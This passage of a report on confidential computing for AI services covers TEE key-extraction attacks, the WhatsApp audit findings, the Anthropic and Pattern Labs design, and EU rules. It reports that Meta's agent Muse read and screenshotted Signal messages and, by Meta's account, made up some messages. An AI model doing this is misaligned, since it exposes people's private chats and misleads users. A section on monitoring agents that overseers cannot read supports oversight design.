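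With the seed, an attacker can forge a report for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not yet released, so the check on v in the company's password protocol gives no protection for that chip. Cloud providers can also load their own signing keys onto AMD processors, but the chip's own key secures the channel used to deliver them, so these keys have the same weakness.

Shen and Qin reported the first flaw in January 2026 and the second in April. AMD acknowledged the first and issued a security brief about it after an embargo that lasted until 12 May. Shen and Qin ran their experiments on EPYC 7413 processors and claim the result only for the Milan generation. They have published the code for the complete attack.

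The next defence is revocation. A manufacturer can publish a list of certificates it no longer vouches for, and a relying party can refuse any report that depends on them. This requires someone to know that the key has leaked, but a thief has no reason to disclose it, and Battering RAM shows that a physical attack can leave no trace. The manufacturer could instead revoke every chip of an affected generation, which would stop the thief but also cut off every honest customer who uses one.

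The company could instead accept only chips from a list it maintains. A list of machines in well-guarded buildings is a strong defence against TEE.fail. It is weaker against the Milan attack, because an intruder who takes over a listed server remotely can extract and keep its seed. Reinstalling the host's software removes the intruder but doesn't change the seed, so the company would have to take that chip off its list permanently.

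A root of trust has a limited life, even though its maker cannot replace it. On 31 March 2026, the security researcher Mark Ermolov announced that he had extracted a root key from Gemini Lake, a family of low-power Intel chips. According to Unmitigated Risk, the key protects the secrets stored in the chip's fuses, and its extraction compromises SGX's whole key hierarchy on that platform. A microcode update cannot change the fuses. Nobody has shown the same attack on Intel's current server processors.

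An attack that extracts a chip's secrets is harder to recover from when the agent has long-term memory. SGX programs can encrypt stored data with a key that the chip derives from those secrets. An operator who keeps old copies of the encrypted disk can wait, perhaps for years, until somebody extracts the secrets from that model of chip, and then decrypt the copies. The company can change a database password, but it can't withdraw customer correspondence that the operator has already copied. The company can reduce the risk by having its own key service supply the disk keys after attestation, because a later leak of the chip's root key would not by itself reveal them.

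## Confidential AI services in use, and what users can check

Apple, Google and Meta run consumer AI features on protected servers, despite the attacks on the underlying chips. These services reach far more people than the research prototypes, but most protect only a model and the conversation with it. A company that wants to protect a whole agent still has to build much of the system itself.

### What the services run on

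Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. At first it ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026 Apple extended it to Google Cloud. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reports that the service there combines Intel TDX, NVIDIA's confidential GPUs and Google's Titan security chip.

Apple wanted the extra capacity partly for "agentic tool use". The new Siri can search a user's emails and photos and take actions in several apps, according to Business Standard's *Apple AI now runs on Google, Nvidia tech*. That makes Private Cloud Compute the closest of these services to an agent platform, although the apps are on the user's device, outside the server's protection.

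Meta's version, Private Processing, handles AI features in WhatsApp such as message summaries. Since May 2026 it has also run Incognito Chat, a temporary conversation with Meta's assistant. According to Tech Times' *Meta Launches Incognito AI Chat Days After Removing Instagram Encryption* (2026), a request reaches Private Processing through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which removes the user's network address. An anonymous credential then shows that the sender has a WhatsApp account without revealing whose it is.

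Incognito Chat has one tool, a web search. For each prompt it can send up to five queries of at most 100 characters each, which go to search providers outside the TEE. Meta says it does not link the queries to a user's identity. But five queries have room for a name, an employer and a medical condition, so their text may identify the user.

| Service | Hardware root of trust | Accelerator protected? | What outsiders can examine | Tools |
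|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute on Apple's chips | Apple | Yes, it is on the main chip | Software, through Apple's research programme | Mostly inference |
| Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Intel, NVIDIA and Google | Yes | Published binaries, and live machines in a research mode | Supports Siri's tool use |
| WhatsApp Private Processing | AMD and NVIDIA | Yes | A public audit; outsiders cannot yet fully rebuild the software | Limited web search |
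| Confidential virtual machines on Azure | Intel or AMD | If the customer rents a confidential GPU | The customer's own code, but not always the first firmware | Whatever the customer installs |

Unlike the other providers, Microsoft rents Azure customers the components and leaves them to write the release policy, as in the earlier example of an encrypted model on an Azure machine. Google also has a consumer service, Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on the company's TPU accelerators.

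Confer, a smaller provider, publishes more of its code than the other providers do. Goodin (2026), in *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did*, reports that Confer's language models and server software are all open source, and that users can verify cryptographically that the server runs this software.

### What auditors found in WhatsApp's system

The security company Trail of Bits examined Private Processing before its launch. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them severe. In the four that the company describes in detail, the system would have passed attestation while an attacker read users' messages.

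The first concerned configuration files that the virtual machine loaded after the hardware had measured it. Someone inside Meta could have added a line that makes Linux load an extra library whenever a program starts. That library could have copied every message to another server, and the measurement would still have matched. Meta now restricts what these files may contain.

The second involved the tables that list a machine's devices for the operating system. The measurement didn't cover them either, so a hostile hypervisor could have added a fake device with permission to read protected memory. Meta wrote a bootloader that checks the tables' signatures.

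The third mistake also matters for the company's key service, which checks the firmware version v before it releases the database password. WhatsApp's app took the version from the attestation report, but an attacker who has broken old firmware can make it report a newer version. AMD also writes the version into the certificate for the chip's signing key. The firmware can't forge this certificate, so the app now reads the version from it. A key service that accepts AMD machines has to read the version from the certificate too.

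The fourth was a missing nonce, which exposed WhatsApp's users to a replay attack like the one with Monday's report in the password example.

Meta fixed 16 of the 28 problems before launch and partly fixed four. It left eight minor ones unfixed and published its reasons. Trail of Bits concludes that TEEs can support private AI features and that other companies are likely to repeat these mistakes. Both conclusions seem fair, since none of the four problems required a flaw in AMD's chip, and reading the chip's documentation more carefully would have prevented at least the third.

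### Connections that reach the wrong machine

A flaw found later is harder to patch. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden into attested TLS, the kind of connection that the company's agent uses to get its password. An attacker can divert a connection meant for a legitimate server to a compromised machine without the client noticing. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The problem affects Private Processing and Contrast, a product of the German company Edgeless Systems.

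Attestation identifies software, and a large service runs the same software on thousands of machines. An attacker who has compromised one approved machine can therefore try to steer other people's connections to it.

A service can limit the damage by keeping a list of its machines. Apple maintains a ledger of every Google Cloud machine in Private Cloud Compute, and nobody can delete or alter an entry without leaving evidence, according to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026). Meta restricts which processors its system trusts and publishes the identities of authorised machines in an external log. The relay also helps by hiding which user sent each request, which makes it harder for an attacker to target one person.

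Apple also requires any component that an attacker could use to extract user data to rely on at least two roots of trust from different vendors. An attacker with a stolen Intel signing key, like the one TEE.fail extracted, would then also need to defeat the other vendor's check. Apple planned to phase in all the protections over the summer of 2026, so the first users of the Google Cloud version did not have the full set.

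### Who does the checking?

Very few users will ever read an attestation report. WhatsApp's app checks it for them, as a former WhatsApp engineer explains in *How WhatsApp Built Cloud AI Without Breaking Its Biggest Promise?* (Code Like Girl). But Meta writes both the app and the server software, and users would not notice if the app skipped a check, as it effectively did with the firmware version.

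Users therefore depend on outside experts, who need to know which software a given measurement identifies. Operators can help most by publishing source code with a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the source gets exactly the same file and hence the same hash. The next best option is to publish binaries, which experts can reverse-engineer, but the work is slow and small backdoors are easy to miss. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress towards reproducible images but had not fully achieved them.

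Operators can also record every approved version in a public transparency log that lets them add entries but not remove them. If phones connect only to servers running software in the log, an operator can't secretly give one dissident's phone a special version of the server, because it would have to publish that version's hash where researchers could see it and ask about it. The log doesn't prevent a bad release, and its usefulness depends on how well people examine it.

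Apple's phones accept only software that Apple has approved, so an intruder at Google can't substitute a different program. This helps a user who distrusts Apple only if outsiders inspect what Apple approves. Apple has said it will offer researchers tools and access to live machines for this purpose. Christoffel (2026) reports in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* that Apple has also added a notice for AI features that send data to Google Cloud.

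Explaining all this to users probably would not make them more willing to use such services. McCall, Carreira and colleagues (2026), in *You do understand that people don't trust technology?*, collected 36 existing explanations of TEEs and used their common themes to write 12 short ones. Each began with one of three opening sentences, used either technical or plain language, and either named a specific threat that a TEE prevents or left it out. They tested these, and later a list of frequently asked questions, on 966 online workers in two surveys.

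Plain explanations that named a specific threat worked best. People usually answered correctly when the text contained the answer, but struggled when they had to infer it. The explanations that improved understanding had little effect on people's willingness to use the technology. An earlier study found that people who understood TEEs were more comfortable sharing data. That study asked about particular conditions for sharing, while McCall and colleagues asked about general feelings of comfort and safety. McCall and colleagues' scenarios involved medical research and smart-home devices, so the result may not apply to an assistant people already use every day.

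Someone who understands TEEs may still be reluctant because they object to what the approved program does with the data, or to the company having built it at all.

### The design from Anthropic and Pattern Labs

In June 2025, the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Confidential Inference Systems*, a general design for services of this kind. The design involves three parties who don't trust each other: the model's owner, the user, and the server provider. It treats protecting the user's data and protecting the model's weights as separate goals, and a service can pursue either one without the other. WhatsApp's system mainly protects the user's data, and phone prototypes such as TZ-LLM protect the model's weights.

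The paper gives two approaches to bringing the accelerator inside the boundary.

An accelerator with native support for confidential computing can isolate, encrypt and attest its own work. In some designs, only the accelerator has the decryption key, so the host forwards ciphertext and needs no TEE, as with Huawei's card in Ascend-CC. In others, a TEE on the main processor decrypts the data and re-encrypts it for the accelerator, as with NVIDIA's H100.

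The alternative is to bridge a TEE on the main processor to an accelerator that has no such features. Either hardware or the hypervisor ensures that only the TEE can reach the accelerator, or the whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, counts as the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is "not airtight", because data travel to the accelerator unencrypted. The accelerator still needs encrypted memory, and its debugging functions must be disabled.

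The paper describes three options for storing the key that decrypts the weights. If the cloud provider's key service holds it, a thief who takes over the model owner's administrator account can change one line of the policy and decrypt the weights. Running the key service on the owner's machine avoids this. The third option is to generate the key inside the TEE and never let it out. A RAND report on protecting model weights effectively requires this option for its two highest security levels, which are meant to withstand theft by governments.

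The owner also has to remove the measurements of retired software from the policy, or an attacker could run an old version with a known bug and obtain the weights.

Versions of the first approach are now in production. Private Processing and the Google Cloud version of Private Cloud Compute both pair a confidential virtual machine with NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. The paper sets out principles and is not evidence that Anthropic serves Claude this way. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that AI companies have a motive to try it, since the same hardware would protect both model weights and users' prompts from theft.

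The design covers only inference, leaving out training, fine-tuning and the links between accelerators. It mentions data that a model receives through MCP, but not the credentials an agent holds or the rules for its tool calls. A company that followed the design fully would have a well-protected model, but would still need a system like Omega to protect the agent that uses it.

### The objection from encrypted messaging

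Some critics think messaging apps shouldn't use these services at all, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, argued in September 2026. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) find AI features less concerning when they run entirely on the user's phone. They doubt that a TEE resolves their concerns when the phone has to send messages to a company's server.

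With end-to-end encryption, the company's servers never hold the keys, so reading a message would require breaking the encryption or compromising one of the phones. With a TEE, the plaintext exists on a machine in the company's building, and its secrecy depends on the chip, the firmware and several hundred details of the kind that the WhatsApp auditors examined. Earlier encrypted services didn't have to choose between these guarantees because their servers only had to store or forward the data, as *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025) explains, whereas an AI feature has to compute on it.

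Tech Policy Press's *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?* argues that people treat an assistant as their own tool, even though it belongs to a corporation that controls where the data go. In a group chat, one member can also share everyone's messages with the assistant.

The operators had given most of their answer before the EFF's article appeared. In *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta promises that the AI features are optional, that the app shows when it uses Private Processing, and that people can keep their most sensitive chats out of AI features with the Advanced Chat Privacy setting. Apple says outsiders can verify its claims. These replies are reasonable when a TEE is compared with an ordinary AI server, where staff can read everything, but weaker against the EFF, which compares it with a message that never leaves the participants' phones.

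Confidential chat also has a benefit to weigh against the risk. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* argues that people who don't feel safe asking about a worrying symptom may not ask at all. For users who would otherwise ask an ordinary chatbot, the TEE is clearly an improvement.

By November the dispute had moved to agents on the device, where a TEE on a server can't restrain them. *AI agents pose new challenge to encrypted messaging privacy* (Shivam) describes a Reuters investigation of Meta's agent, Muse, after a Meta employee said Muse had reminded her to answer a message on Signal. In tests, Muse read Signal messages on Android through its access to notifications, and on a Mac it opened Signal and took screenshots, all without breaking any encryption. Meta replied that Muse uses only permissions that users grant, and that Muse had made up some of the messages that employees reported.

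Signal responded with a block on AI assistants. Klosowski (2026) calls it a useful new barrier in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*. On iPhones, the block prevents screenshots by default. On Android, it switches on when Signal detects an assistant trying to read the screen, but some phones don't allow this detection. It's FOSS's *Signal Takes a Radical Step to Block Gemini and Siri* reports that Macs have no protection yet. Anyone in a conversation can also turn the block off and expose the others' messages.

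Meta was planning an encrypted mode for Muse that would hide users' activity from the company, according to a journalist quoted in *Risky* (2026). Such a mode could protect what Muse sends to Meta's servers, but it wouldn't stop Muse from reading the sister's message.

### Watching an agent that nobody can read

An ordinary AI company can look for misuse by running automatic filters over conversations and having employees read the suspicious ones. If the operator can't see inside the service, its employees can't do that review. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, told the BBC that users of Incognito Chat have to place a great deal of trust in the AI not to lead them astray. Tech Times notes that if it does, there is no log of its responses.

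The obvious remedy is to put the monitor inside the TEE and attest it, as researchers did with the guardrails they tested in 2026. Deciding what the monitor should do when it finds something is harder.

Take a hypothetical service with 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are serious attempts at misuse. A monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

- correct alarms: 100 × 0.9 = 90
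- false alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

More than 99% of the alarms are false. Reviewers at an ordinary company could sort through them, but here they can't read the conversations. The service could have the monitor refuse suspicious requests, but that would turn away 10,000 innocent people a day, and guilty users could rephrase and try again. It could send flagged conversations to reviewers, but then the company could read some private conversations and would have to tell users so. Or the monitor could report only the number of alarms, which would show trends but not identify anyone. With anonymous credentials like WhatsApp's, the operator also can't tell whether fifty alarms came from one person.

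A misbehaving agent poses the same problem. As the customer, the company with the support agent can run its own monitor in the confidential virtual machine and have it encrypt the full log to a key that only the company holds. The company can then see everything its agent does without revealing any of it to the infrastructure operator.

The model's developer may be one of those. If it releases its weights into a customer's TEE, it can no longer see whether the customer uses them to write malware. It could set its key service to release the decryption key for the weights only if the measurement includes an approved monitor. Every update to the monitor would then change the measurement, and each relying party would have to approve the new one. An agent with long-running tasks in memory also can't always restart for each update.

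The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry's trade body, summarises its submissions to the US standards institute NIST and to the British government in *Securing the Agentic Future*. The submissions cover, among other subjects, the monitoring constraints that confidential computing imposes and the difficulty of patching agents that keep state. The consortium's main recommendation is still wider use of TEEs. It wants each agent to have a short-lived identity tied to its measurement instead of a fixed access key, and it wants key services to release credentials only after attestation.

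These recommendations address stolen credentials and impostors but do much less about prompt injection. The WhatsApp audit alone makes it hard to accept the stronger claim Martinez makes on the Consortium's behalf in *Agentic AI Security is moving fast. Here’s where to start*, that extending protection to GPUs "closes the last major gap".

### Adoption and legal requirements

In a 2025 survey by the market-research company IDC, 18% of organisations said they used confidential computing in production, and another 57% were piloting it, though a pilot may never reach production. The Confidential Computing Consortium, whose members sell the technology, sponsored the survey. The figures cover any use of confidential computing, even a single protected database at a bank, so they don't show how many organisations use it to run agents.

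The EU's AI Act does not specifically require protection of data in use, although vendors sometimes claim that European law does. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity, with measures against attacks on confidentiality where appropriate. Article 55 requires adequate protection for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. Neither article mentions TEEs or the encryption of data in use. A company could use a TEE to help it comply, but it could also argue that other measures are enough.

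The claim has a better basis in DORA, the EU's regulation on the digital resilience of financial firms. Article 9 requires them to maintain high standards of confidentiality for data "whether at rest, in use or in transit". Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, which sets out detailed rules under DORA, requires a firm's encryption policy to cover data in use where necessary. If the firm can't encrypt data in use, it must process the data in a separated and protected environment or take equivalent measures. A bank therefore has to consider how to protect data in use, and a TEE is an obvious way to do it, but the law doesn't prescribe one.

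The Confidential Computing Consortium asks the United States to define assurance levels for "Confidential AI", so that providers can show they are technically unable to read users' data. It asks Britain to push for a common format for the attestation reports of AMD, Intel, Arm and NVIDIA. A common format would help the company's key service, which now needs separate code for each vendor's evidence.

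However, the AI Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically (Article 12) and the organisations that use them to keep any logs they control for at least six months (Article 26). A firm that screens job applicants with an AI agent could hardly meet these requirements with a service that advertises keeping no logs. It could instead run the agent in its own confidential virtual machine and store the encrypted logs itself, as long as it also keeps the decryption key.
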